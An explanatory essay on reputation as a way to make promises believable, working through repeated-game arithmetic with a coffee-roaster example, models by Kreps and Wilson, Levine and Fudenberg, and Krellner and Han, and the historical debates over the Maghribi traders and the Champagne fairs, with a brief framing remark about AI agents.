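# Reputation as a commitment device for people and AI agents, and where it fails

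## What problem does reputation solve when people make promises?

A party's reputation is what others believe about its future conduct, based on what they know of its past conduct. Economists treat reputation as one of several ways to make a promise believable. Someone who will lose future dealings by breaking her word has a reason to keep it, and the people she deals with can see that she has this reason. Whether this also works for AI agents has become a practical question. AI agents are software systems that use AI models to pursue goals, operate tools and deal with others under little supervision, and the people who run them can copy, reconfigure or replace them.

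A café owner wants to buy coffee from a roaster in another town, who asks for $25 a sack in advance. A sack of good beans costs him $15 to fill and is worth $32 to her, so if both do as agreed, he gains $10 and she gains $7. But once he has her $25, he can send nothing and keep it all. If the two will never deal again and no court will hear the case, cheating is more profitable for him, whatever he promised. She can work this out before she pays, so she does not pay, and both lose a deal they wanted. Having him ship first does not help, because then she has a reason to cheat.

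The roaster's promise adds little by itself. An honest roaster and a dishonest one would both make it, because it requires no sacrifice from either and doesn't change what either gains afterwards. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and the other side knows this. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an extreme case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear silence, but the two may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner once he is free and find none. The losses can be much larger than a sack of coffee. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining among future AI systems, Leskelä notes that parties who cannot bind themselves to peaceful agreements keep spending on arms and forgo trade that would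 have benefited them all.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling's remedy was to change what one will later want to do, and to let the other side see the change. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of this idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

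The house buyer limits his own choices to put pressure on an opponent. Someone making a promise does the same to reassure a partner, and Schelling thought a promise was necessary whenever an agreement leaves either side an incentive to cheat. A commitment device is anything that prevents someone from breaking a promise or penalizes them for breaking it, so that others can believe the promise. The roaster can choose from four such devices.

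He could sign a contract. Schelling pointed out that corporations count the "right" to be sued among their legal privileges, since nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. But a contract helps only if a court will enforce it and can reach the assets of whoever breaks it. It also covers only what a court can check. Spagnolo and Dini, writing on procurement, describe features of goods and services that both parties can observe but neither can prove to a judge. The café owner can taste that the beans are stale, for example, but may have no way to show it a year later. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, objects more fundamentally that an appeal to the state begs the question, since someone must explain what commits officials to punish those who break contracts and leave alone those who don't. He answers that officials hold privileged positions,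 which they could lose if they fail in their duties. On that view, the contract itself depends on something close to reputation.

The bean supplier could leave a deposit with a third party, who pays it to the café if the beans do not come. Since cheating gains him $15 more than delivering, a deposit of more than $15 removes the temptation, provided the third party can tell whether he delivered. But the money sits idle in the meantime, and the third party may agree to cancel the commitment. In Schelling's house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such commitments and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. The deposit would then work because the institution had its own reputation to protect.

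The roaster could give his word of honour. Schelling asked his readers to imagine a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so saying it is enough to commit someone. If only some people treat it as binding, they alone can commit themselves this way, and only if everybody knows who they are. That condition is hard to meet among strangers, because the café owner cannot see whether the roaster is honourable, and a dishonest roaster has every reason to pretend he is.

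A person who makes a promise can also stake his reputation on keeping it. This doesn't require a judge, money set aside, or knowledge of his character. Schelling called it a potent means of commitment and "sometimes the only means". It requires an audience that knows both what he promised and what he did, and such an audience has become much easier to assemble. Because the cost of collecting and spreading customer feedback has fallen, Bakos and Dellarocas ask in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?* whether online ratings could more efficiently serve some of the purposes for which societies now rely on the threat of litigation.

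The choice of commitment device may also affect how much people trust strangers in general. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, ran web-based experiments that simulated online market transactions. Reputation systems could make participants more trusting of people in general and more trustworthy themselves, while contracts and repeated dealings with the same partner did not. In a separate survey experiment, participants who recalled their eBay feedback scores became more trusting and more trustworthy. These results concern general attitudes and don't show how large a temptation a reputation can restrain, which is a matter of arithmetic.

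### When keeping faith pays

Suppose the café owner wants a sack every month, and no café, including hers, will buy again from a roaster who has failed to deliver even once. The roaster earns 10 each month if he keeps delivering, but if he fails to deliver, he earns 25 once and nothing afterwards.

To compare the two he has to put a present value on future months. The discount factor, written d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's gain is worth today, including the chance that there is a next period. If a dollar next month is worth 98 cents to him today, and there is a 90 per cent chance that he will still be trading by then, d is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. Next month's 10 is worth 10d today, the following month's 10d², and so on. The sum of the whole series is

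10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise pays when 10/(1 − d) is at least 25, so d must be at least 0.6. At d = 0.5, honest business is worth 20 and the roaster does better to cheat. It is worth 25 at 0.6, 50 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.9. If the roaster values next month's income as much as this month's and d reflects only the chance of staying in business, a value of 0.6 means he can expect two and a half months of trade, counting the present one. So even a short expected future can be enough to make keeping the promise pay, at least when the temptation is this small.

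The same sum explains why people trust some partners more readily than others. Leskelä remarks that lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems less risky than lending it to a stranger, simply because siblings will go on dealing with each other. The value of d is higher between siblings, so the explanation holds even if the sibling is no more honest than the stranger.

Cabral's lecture notes, *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2005), derive the threshold in a general form. A seller receives a price of 1 and spends e on making a product that works; buyers who receive a dud never pay again. Trust can last if the discount factor, d, exceeds e, the cost of performing as a share of the price. For the roaster that share is 15/25, which gives 0.6 again. A reputation that secures a small order may not secure a large one, because the threshold rises with the value of a breach if honest profit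 stays the same. With honest profit still at 10, d would have to reach 0.8 if a breach were worth 50 instead of 25, and 0.9 if it were worth 100.

Mild punishment also raises the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. In Myerson's prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by acting aggressively whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were friendly. Two friendly players earn 30 each per round, an aggressive player who meets a friendly one earns 50, and two aggressive players earn 20 each. If the players meet repeatedly, with no fixed end, and one aggressive act turns both of them aggressive for good, friendliness can last when the discount factor is above 2/3. A discount factor of 0.4 would be enough if a breach left the offender with nothing in later rounds, but the 20 he still earns each round makes cheating more attractive.

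Uneven profits have a similar effect. Cabral uses a model of lending to show that the worst period determines whether reputation works, because a borrower is then most tempted to run off with the money. Suppose the roaster earns 15 in good months and 5 in bad months, which are equally likely, so that his average profit is still 10, and a breach still gains him 25. In a bad month he compares 25 with 5 plus the value of his future trade, so he delivers only if d is at least 2/3. A roaster with a discount factor of 0.63 would therefore keep his word if profits were steady, but break it in the first bad month if they varied.

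Trust can sustain itself once people expect it, but this doesn't guarantee that it will arise. If every café owner expects the roaster to send nothing, none of them pays, so he has no future trade to protect, and their distrust is as stable as trust would have been. Cabral and Myerson both find this distrustful outcome in the same games that support cooperation. Myerson stresses that the cooperative outcome depends on the distrustful one, because the believable threat of a switch to distrust makes the roaster behave well.

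### Informing and punishing

So far, the café owner trusts the roaster only because he would lose future sales if he broke his promise. But she can also learn from his reputation what he is like, such as whether he knows his trade, whether he is careful, and whether he would deliver even if nobody could punish him. Cabral would use "trust" for expecting someone to *do* something and "reputation" for believing someone to *be* something, though he admits that economists use the terms in many different ways. In everyday speech, "reputation" covers both, and both affect whether a promise is believable.

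Reputation therefore informs others about what a party is like and punishes bad behavior through the loss of future business. Both effects are visible on eBay, where Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change that made the market more transparent. Sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to behave better and receive better ratings afterwards. Their ratings were still worse than those of other sellers, so buyers could still use ratings to tell sellers apart. The researchers conclude that transparency improved the market mainly by discouraging sellers from cutting corners, which is an effect of punishment.

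Each job can fail while the other still works. A roaster with an excellent record who is about to retire has shown that he is skilled and punctual, but he has no future sales to lose by breaking a promise. A roaster who is the only supplier for a hundred miles can have a terrible reputation and keep his customers, because they know his record but have no one else to buy from. A newcomer may have years of future trade to lose, which gives him a strong reason to keep his promises, but nobody knows whether he can roast coffee. Most real decisions to trust depend on both jobs, as do models in which others are unsure what type of party they face. In *Trust and betrayals*, for instance, Pei (2021) analyses a patient player who wants to win others' trust but gains by betraying it, and who is the only one who knows how large that gain is.

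### What the mechanism needs

The café owner's confidence rests on five conditions, which the example has so far taken for granted.

- The roaster keeps a lasting identity. If he could cheat under one name and open under another next month at no cost, the loss of a good name would not hurt him, and Cabral shows that trust then collapses. A new name has to cost something, in advertising or in low prices during the first months. In the coffee example that cost must be more than 15/d, or 18.75 at a discount factor of 0.8.

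- Others can see what he does. Schelling listed promises whose fulfilment nobody can observe reliably, such as a vote sold in a secret ballot or an employee's undertaking not to steal from stock. People then tie the bargain to something visible, like the size of the inventory loss, and accept that it is an imperfect sign. Accidents blur the picture as well. If good sacks sometimes go missing in the post, buyers who desert a roaster for ever after one loss will ruin honest ones, and buyers who overlook every loss invite cheating. Cabral's solution is a penalty that lasts for a limited time, which means that honest sellers too will now and then lose custom they did not deserve to lose.

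- Somebody remembers. The buyer who punishes need not be the one who suffered, and Cabral's model works equally well with a new buyer every period, provided that each of them can observe the history. This is the use of a record: the stored observations of past conduct, such as ratings, histories or gossip, from which people form a reputation.

- There is a future worth protecting. Myerson shows that a promise to be friendly in the second and last round of a prisoners' dilemma is worthless, since nothing follows that could punish a breach. Schelling suggested creating continuity where there is none by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. That limits the loss, though the final instalment still has nothing after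 it.

- Conduct stays fairly steady. A record describes what the roaster did under the circumstances of the time. It is a guide to next month only as long as his skill, his disposition and his reasons for delivering remain roughly what they were, and a buyer who reads the record from outside may not notice when one of them has changed.

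## How does a record of past conduct make a promise believable?

In the coffee trade, trust and distrust can each sustain themselves, and so can many arrangements in between. Suppose cafés buy only in even-numbered months, because they expect the roaster to cheat in odd-numbered ones and nobody would hold it against him later. He still delivers in even months if 10/(1 − d²) is at least 25, which requires a discount factor d of at least about 0.78. Half the possible trade never happens, but the arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that no café or roaster can do better by changing course alone.

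The folk theorem generalises the example. Roughly, if the parties are patient enough, repeated dealings can support almost any pattern of gains that leaves each party better off than the worst the others could force on it. *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides (Manea, 2016), gives a version in which one long-lived party meets a series of partners who each deal only once, like a roaster who sells to a different café every month. A long future and a good memory therefore make cooperation possible, but they don't guarantee it. Economists and biologists have looked for what might make it more likely, and one answer is a little doubt about other people's character.

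### Imitating an honest type

Repeated dealing cannot make a promise believable when everyone knows the date of the last deal. If the roaster will retire in five years, nobody buys in his final month, because he would have no future sales to lose by cheating. His conduct in the month before cannot change that, so he would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

The economist Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store that wants to scare off competitors. In one town after another, a different rival decides whether to open a shop. The store earns more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if they share the market, and −1 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 0 by staying out, an amount b between 0 and 1 by sharing the market, and b − 1, a loss, in a price war. The store would like rivals to believe it will fight, but a price war in the last town is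 pointless because no rivals remain to scare off. By the same backward reasoning, the store never fights in any town.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption. Rivals now think there is a small chance that the store is a tough type, with a lasting preference for fighting. An ordinary store can exploit this doubt by imitating the tough type. If it gives way even once, everyone knows it is ordinary and all later rivals enter. If it fights, it loses 1 today but leaves rivals unsure. With many towns still to come, even an ordinary store would certainly fight, so rivals stay out and there is no price war.

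The doubt can be very small. With n towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the store is tough is above bⁿ. Kreps and Wilson work through an example with b = 1/2 and an initial belief of 1/10. The threshold is 1/16 with four towns left and 1/8 with three, so every rival stays out until the third-last town. There, an ordinary store would fight with probability 1/3. The overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is low enough for the rival to risk entering. If the store fights, the belief that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. An initial belief of one in a thousand would keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

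The same method works for a promise. Suppose a different café deals with the retiring roaster each month and knows about every earlier delivery. A café risks $25 to gain $7, so it buys only if the chance of delivery is at least 25/32, or about 0.78. With n months left, it buys if it puts the probability that the roaster always delivers at (25/32)ⁿ or more. If cafés start with a probability of 1 per cent and the roaster doesn't discount the future, even an opportunistic roaster delivers every month while at least 20 months remain, counting the present one. Over five years, he delivers for the first 41 months, or the first 50 if cafés start at 10 per cent. After that, he may take the money without delivering at any time, and trade soon dwindles.

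Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results from a different kind of doubt. In their model, the established firm loses by fighting in any single market, but rivals suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. People can learn from a record only if they are unsure about the person behind it, and Milgrom and Roberts stress that without any such doubt the firm's past would be irrelevant. Even after a long run of price wars, the next rival would expect a peaceful response, because it would be certain that fighting doesn't pay.

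Even when rivals are unsure what type of firm they face, the firm must have enough to gain in the future to make its reputation worth protecting. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to acquire it, when the horizon is longer and the discount factor, the weight the firm puts on future profits, is higher. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store that earns 2 in each town where it has no rival gives way to the first rival that enters if its discount factor is below 1/3.

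Reputation can support bad conduct as well as good. When Kreps and Wilson let a firm and its single rival both have a reputation for toughness, the two could fight a long price war, both losing money while each waited for the other to give in.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave as these models predict. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested a closely related one and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

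### How long observers can go on doubting

A known last month is a special case. The more general result covers a party with an indefinite future and removes much of the uncertainty that the folk theorem leaves. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers one long-lived party who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but observes all previous play. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that this party always acts the way it would most like to commit to acting. Then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient party earns almost as much as it would if it could commit, which rules out outcomes in which nobody ever trusts it.

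The proof, which Manea sets out, limits how often observers can be wrong. Let m be the prior probability that the roaster is a committed type, who always delivers. Let n be the belief at which observers start to trust, in the sense that they will buy once they think the chance of delivery this month is above n. This belief concerns his conduct this month and not his character, since an opportunist may deliver as well. If the roaster in fact always delivers, the number of months, k, in which observers can still doubt him is at most

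k ≤ ln(m)/ln(n).

A committed type always delivers, so each delivery raises observers' belief that he is committed. By Bayes' rule, the new belief equals the old one divided by the probability observers had given to a delivery. If that probability was n or less, the delivery is a surprise and multiplies the belief by at least 1/n. After k surprises, a belief that started at m is at least m/nᵏ, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent. With m = 0.01 and n = 0.5, each surprise at least doubles the belief, so six surprises raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent. A seventh would take it past 100 per cent, so k is at most 6.

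The café needs more reassurance than this. Its n is about 0.78, so the limit is 18 months. The table gives the limit for several values of n.

| Prior chance of a committed type (m) | Trust begins at n = 0.5 | Trust begins at n = 0.78 | Trust begins at n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 18 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 27 | 65 |

Making the prior ten times smaller raises the limit on doubtful months by only a few if observers trust easily, but by more than twenty if they are demanding. The doubtful months need not come first or in a row. Observers might trust the roaster for a year and then doubt him for a while, as long as the total number of doubtful months stays within the limit.

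The limit covers only months in which observers see what he does. A café that refuses to pay sees no delivery, learns nothing and can go on doubting for ever. Levine and Fudenberg state their main result for games in which both sides move at the same time, which avoids this difficulty. To fit the roaster into such a game, suppose he has to fill a sack every month before he knows whether anyone will order it, and the whole town can see whether he has. An unsold sack costs him $15. With k = 18, his average monthly profit from always filling the sack is at least

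10d¹⁸ − 15(1 − d¹⁸).

This is $9.55 if d is 0.999, close to the $10 he would earn if everyone trusted him from the start. It falls to $5.86 at 0.99 and is negative at 0.9, where the guarantee is worthless to him. The theorem therefore requires far more patience than the repeated deal with a café owner who already expects him to deliver, where a d of 0.6 was enough.

Observers must also interpret the record correctly. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows how a slight misunderstanding can undo the result. In its example, a firm chooses high or low quality, and consumers see only an imperfect sign of its choice, such as a review. Suppose high quality earns a good review 90 per cent of the time and low quality 50 per cent. A firm that could commit to high quality would earn 2 per period. If everyone knew the firm was an ordinary one, it could earn at most 1.75. If consumers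 instead see a small chance that the firm is committed to high quality, a patient firm can usually earn almost 2.

If consumers wrongly believe that a committed firm would get good reviews 91 per cent of the time, but no real firm can exceed 90 per cent in the long run, then even a firm that always provides high quality comes to look like an ordinary one. The gain from reputation disappears. Vong proves that this happens however small the error is, as long as the error makes commitment the worse explanation of what consumers see. Reputation survives if consumers can imagine some kind of committed firm that fits the evidence.

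Vong's result concerns an extremely patient firm with an endless record, and small errors take a long time to matter. If expectations are 91 per cent instead of 90, it would take almost 8,000 reviews, on average, to shift the odds against commitment by a factor of 100. If they are 95 per cent, it would take about 220. The smaller error would therefore matter to a large online seller but not to a village roaster.

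### When third parties reward and punish

So far, the people who read the record have been customers, who punish a cheat by declining a bad deal. But cooperation often means doing someone a favour she may never be able to return, in the hope that somebody else will help later. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties reward those who treated others well.

Suppose café owners in a town lend each other spare grinders when one breaks. Lending costs the lender $10 in trouble and is worth $40 to the borrower. Everyone lends unless she knows that the person asking has refused others, and q is the chance that she knows the record. Over a period in which each owner lends once and borrows once, a reliable lender gains 40 − 10 = 30. An owner who always refuses saves the $10, but gets help only from people who don't know her record, so she gains 40(1 − q) on average. Lending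 pays if 30 is more than 40(1 − q), which means that q must exceed 1/4. In general, the condition is

q > c/b,

where c is the cost of helping and b is now the benefit to the person helped. The chance of knowing a partner's record plays the part that the discount factor played in the repeated deal. If gossip reaches only one owner in five, favours at this price will dry up.

The condition assumes that people turn away cheats, but whether they do depends on how others judge them for it. Nowak and Sigmund introduced a simple rule for judging, called image scoring, in 1998. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) describes a version in which observers think well of anyone who helps and badly of anyone who refuses, whatever the circumstances. An owner who turns away a notorious cheat therefore loses her good reputation, and others who then refuse her may lose theirs too. If she foresees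 this, she lends to the cheat to protect her reputation, and the cheat goes unpunished.

A better rule has to distinguish a justified refusal from cheating, so observers also need to consider whom someone refused. The table compares image scoring with three rules that do this.

| What someone does | Image scoring | Stern judging | Blame only for refusing the good | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
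| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Good | Bad | Good | No change |
| Refuses a bad person | Bad | Good | Good | No change |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that can maintain cooperation, known as the "leading eight". Staying is one of them. Another, Standing, resembles the rule that blames people only for refusing to cooperate with the good. According to Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, the most successful norms give a good reputation both to people who cooperate with the good and to people who refuse to cooperate with the bad. Staying does nearly the same thing, because a good person keeps her reputation when she refuses to cooperate with a bad person.

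As in the folk theorem, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that even under a good norm, universal refusal to help is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by helping if everyone else ignores reputations. They trained groups of ten simple computer programs that learned by trial and error, with a central authority assigning reputations by stern judging. Evolutionary models predict about 70 per cent cooperation when the benefit of helping is five times the cost. At that ratio, the programs cooperated hardly more than under an ineffective norm, and even at a ratio of ten they reached only about 40 per cent. They usually learned to ignore reputations and defect. The researchers stabilised cooperation by both adding some programs with fixed behaviour that steered the others and giving each learner an extra reward that depended on how well its strategy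 would do against itself.

Norms like stern judging also run into trouble when people form their opinions privately, because whether a refusal was justified depends on the reputation of the person refused, and observers may disagree about it. If each observer independently misjudges 5 per cent of people, any two observers will disagree about 9.5 per cent of people on average. An owner who refuses someone she believes is a cheat will then look like a cheat to observers who think that person is honest. They may refuse her in turn, so a single mistake can spread. Proposed remedies include gossip, which brings opinions into line, and a public institution whose judgement everyone adopts.

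### What a public promise adds

Krellner and Han avoid the disagreement by letting public promises determine which actions observers judge. In each round of their model:

1. Two people meet at random, and each decides whether to offer a commitment to cooperate. A careful person offers it only to a partner she considers good.
2. If both offer, the commitment is public and each pays a fixed cost to make it. If either declines, there is no commitment.
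3. They play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner a larger benefit.
4. Everyone else watches. If the two had committed, observers think well of those who cooperated and badly of those who defected. If not, nobody's reputation changes.

The promise establishes what observers can hold against each player afterwards, so even an unenforceable promise has a function, although an honest roaster and a dishonest one would say the same words. It doesn't change the payoffs of the current round, in which defecting is still more profitable. A careful person can also avoid a suspected cheat by declining to commit, which doesn't harm her reputation even if observers don't share her suspicion.

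Krellner and Han argue that the commitment has to be mutual for this to work. If observers judged someone when only she had committed, her partner could escape judgement by never committing, and she would have no reason to commit either. If they judged her when only her partner had committed, a known cheat could force her into a deal by making a promise.

One study simulated populations of 100 people who could follow any of nine strategies, each combining one of three rules for when to commit with one of three rules for when to cooperate. At the start, nobody committed or cooperated. People tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched strategy at random. In the standard setting, where observers misperceived 1 per cent of actions, cooperation rose above 70 per cent in almost every case where the benefit exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and committing. Cooperation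 was lower when errors were frequent or changes of strategy were rare, but it never vanished.

When benefits were moderate, the most common strategy was to commit only with people of good reputation and to cooperate only after both had committed. With a benefit of 5.5 and a commitment cost of 1, one person using this strategy among outright defectors had a 97 per cent chance of eventually converting everyone, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy that spread purely by luck.

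But once most people kept their promises, those who committed with anybody did slightly better than those who checked reputations, because they never turned away an honest partner by mistake. As these trusting people multiplied, so did fakers, who committed and then defected. The most successful fakers also checked reputations, and committed only with people worth tricking. This may explain why cooperation declined when benefits were very large compared with the cost of committing. Krellner and Han suggest that it might therefore help to spend extra on a commitment, as couples do on a lavish wedding, though people in their model could not choose how much to spend.

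The model assumes that everyone sees every action and knows without error whether a commitment existed. Krellner and Han did not test whether cooperation survives when some people don't see the promise or the action. Someone nobody trusts may also never get another chance to commit, so an honest person with very bad luck could be shut out permanently.

In their model every promise has the same content, which is to cooperate. Real promises vary with circumstances, and a reputation for keeping them can be more useful than one for always doing the same thing. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) describes a firm whose costs are low half the time and high the other half. Supplying high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high, so a firm known for constant high quality would average 0. A firm known for keeping its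 word can promise high quality when costs are low and admit to low quality when they are high. Customers stay away when it admits to low quality, so it earns 0 in those periods and averages 0.5 overall.

Customers in this model see the current promise and whether the firm kept its earlier ones. Some firms are honest and keep their word whenever they can, while others are opportunists. If the firm is patient enough, both types can earn nearly as much as if they could bind themselves to their promises, but two further conditions must hold. One is that the firm must usually know, when it makes a promise, what it will be able to deliver. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, did not know this in 1992. It promised to share domestic profits with its workers, then suffered losses abroad that made the bonuses hard to pay.

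The other condition is that each course of action is sometimes impossible. If firms can always deliver low quality, both types might promise only that and keep the promise every time. Their perfect records would give customers no reason to believe a promise of high quality. If low quality is sometimes impossible, perhaps because an inspector is present, even an honest firm has to promise high quality occasionally, so customers can learn something from whether firms keep such promises.

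More information can even leave a firm worse off. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, customers see every past promise and action, and a patient firm may earn strictly less than it would if it could bind itself. Keeping its word is no longer enough to build a reputation for honesty, because customers also look at whether it made the promises an honest firm would have made.

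## How well has reputation enforced agreements among people?

The best-known historical test of reputation concerns Jewish merchants of the eleventh century, whom historians call the Maghribi traders because they came from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and north Africa west of Egypt). A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by sending his goods to another Maghribi in Palermo, who sold them for him. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to see the sale.

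### The Maghribi traders

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that these merchants dealt with the problem by forming a "coalition" whose members hired one another as agents, reported misconduct in their letters, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

Greif argues that merchants boycott an agent who cheated someone else because a known cheat costs more to keep honest. Suppose an agent handles goods worth 100 that he could steal, his discount factor is 0.9, and there is a 20 per cent chance each season that his employer will stop trading for unrelated reasons. If that happens, an agent with a clean record finds another employer straight away. A fee of w per season is therefore worth w/(1 − 0.9) to him if he stays honest, so a fee of 10 is enough to deter theft. A known cheat can't find another employer, so the fee is worth only w/(1 − 0.9 ×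 0.8) to him, and a merchant would have to pay him 28 per season to keep him honest.

Greif assumes in this model that all agents are equally prone to cheat, so reputation works entirely by punishing those who do. As in the coffee trade, it also depends on expectations. If merchants expected others to keep hiring a cheat, he would have as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent, and nobody would have a reason to avoid him.

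Historians know these traders almost entirely from papers that a synagogue in Fustat kept in a storeroom because they might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 of them, mostly letters. Some of the letters describe what looks like a boycott. Around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya complained that people became hostile to him and that those who owed him money conspired to withhold it. Another trader, Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, was rumoured to have embezzled a Maghribi's money. He wrote that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into business with him.

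Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that Maghribi traders registered partnerships in court, had judges certify their accounts, and sued each other over debts. If a Jewish court failed them, the traders could turn to Muslim judges, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also did business with Muslims, whom a Maghribi boycott would not have restrained in the same way.

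Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Much of the news was also disputed. One distressed agent wrote to ask his principal how he could believe accusations from a man like Yusuf. A merchant in Palermo went into partnership with someone despite hearing bad reports about him. If an accused trader had to pay compensation before others would deal with him again, merchants also had a motive to make false accusations.

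Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. In everything his critics cited, he found at most four cases in which a court had settled a dispute between a merchant and an overseas agent, all of them in Jewish courts. At most six of the 745 documents in Gil's main collection, or 0.8 per cent, are court papers about trade disputes. On dealings with outsiders, he counted six to ten Muslim agents and partners in his critics' references, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. He added that a boycott doesn't require everyone to have heard the news, as long as merchants can and do enquire before hiring an agent.

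The case of Yahya shows how closely courts and reputation could be connected. His accuser had already gone to court several times without getting his money, and now threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west" unless the court settled the matter. Yahya wanted a judge to clear his name so that the other traders would relent. The head of the Jewish community in North Africa comforted him by saying that his accuser had done this sort of thing before and that people remembered it. Making false accusations could therefore damage the accuser's own reputation, which partly answers Edwards and Ogilvie's worry about them.

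The two sides have since come to agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the abstract of the later version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a web of trusted associates helped to enforce contracts informally, though they deny that it was exclusive or had clear membership. Greif says that courts supported reputation by making misconduct public and defining what counted as misconduct. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also finds that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed.

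How much each mechanism contributed remains in dispute, and it may never be settled from the letters. Greif himself notes that a small number of lawsuits is consistent with either a useless court or one so effective that nobody dares to cheat. A small number of boycotts is ambiguous in the same way. There is evidence in the letters that traders with no part in a quarrel sometimes punished the accused, but the letters can't be used to determine how many agents cheated undetected or would have been honest anyway. The punishment also didn't always fit the facts. According to Greif, Goldberg found that Abun cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or extending his business network afterwards.

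### Judges who kept the record

As a market grows, merchants find it harder to rely on news by letter. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, studied this problem using the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant there could deliver poor cloth and leave before the buyer noticed.

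In theory, a community can enforce honesty by itself if everybody knows what everybody else has done. Suppose two honest traders earn 1 each, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 and the partner loses L. The cheat's next partner punishes him by cheating him, and the community then forgives him. If L is 1, this keeps traders honest when the discount factor is at least 1/2. If L is 3, the discount factor must be at least 3/4, because a cheat has to accept a loss of 3 before he can return to honest trade, and an impatient trader would rather cheat again.

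In a large market, keeping everyone so well informed would cost too much. The researchers' solution was a judge who gives people only the information they need:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats him may complain, but only if he made his enquiry first.
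4. The judge can award damages but has no power to collect them.
5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this and tells the next merchant who asks.

Suppose an enquiry costs 0.1, and the other figures are as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat's future trade is worth 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1, so he will pay damages up to that amount to keep his record clean. Damages of more than 1 are enough to make cheating unprofitable. With a discount factor of 0.5, his future trade is worth only 0.9, so he would refuse to pay damages above 1 and the judge could not deter him from cheating.

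The third rule discourages merchants from saving the fee and leaving the checking to others, because a merchant who doesn't ask loses his right to complain. The system is still vulnerable to a dishonest judge, who could demand a bribe from an honest merchant by threatening to damage his record. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, but they don't claim it can survive all of them.

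The model explains how a judge without police could enforce a contract, but the judges at Champagne may not have been in that position. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts and had appointed special wardens for the fairs by the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed with them for business. According to a review on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant, the commercial rules that such judges supposedly applied, ever existed as a legal code.

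The fairs are therefore poor evidence that merchants can do without the state. But even the counts relied on the threat of lost trade when their soldiers could not reach an offender. In 1242–3, after Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation. He did not govern Piacenza, and most of the people he threatened had done nothing wrong.

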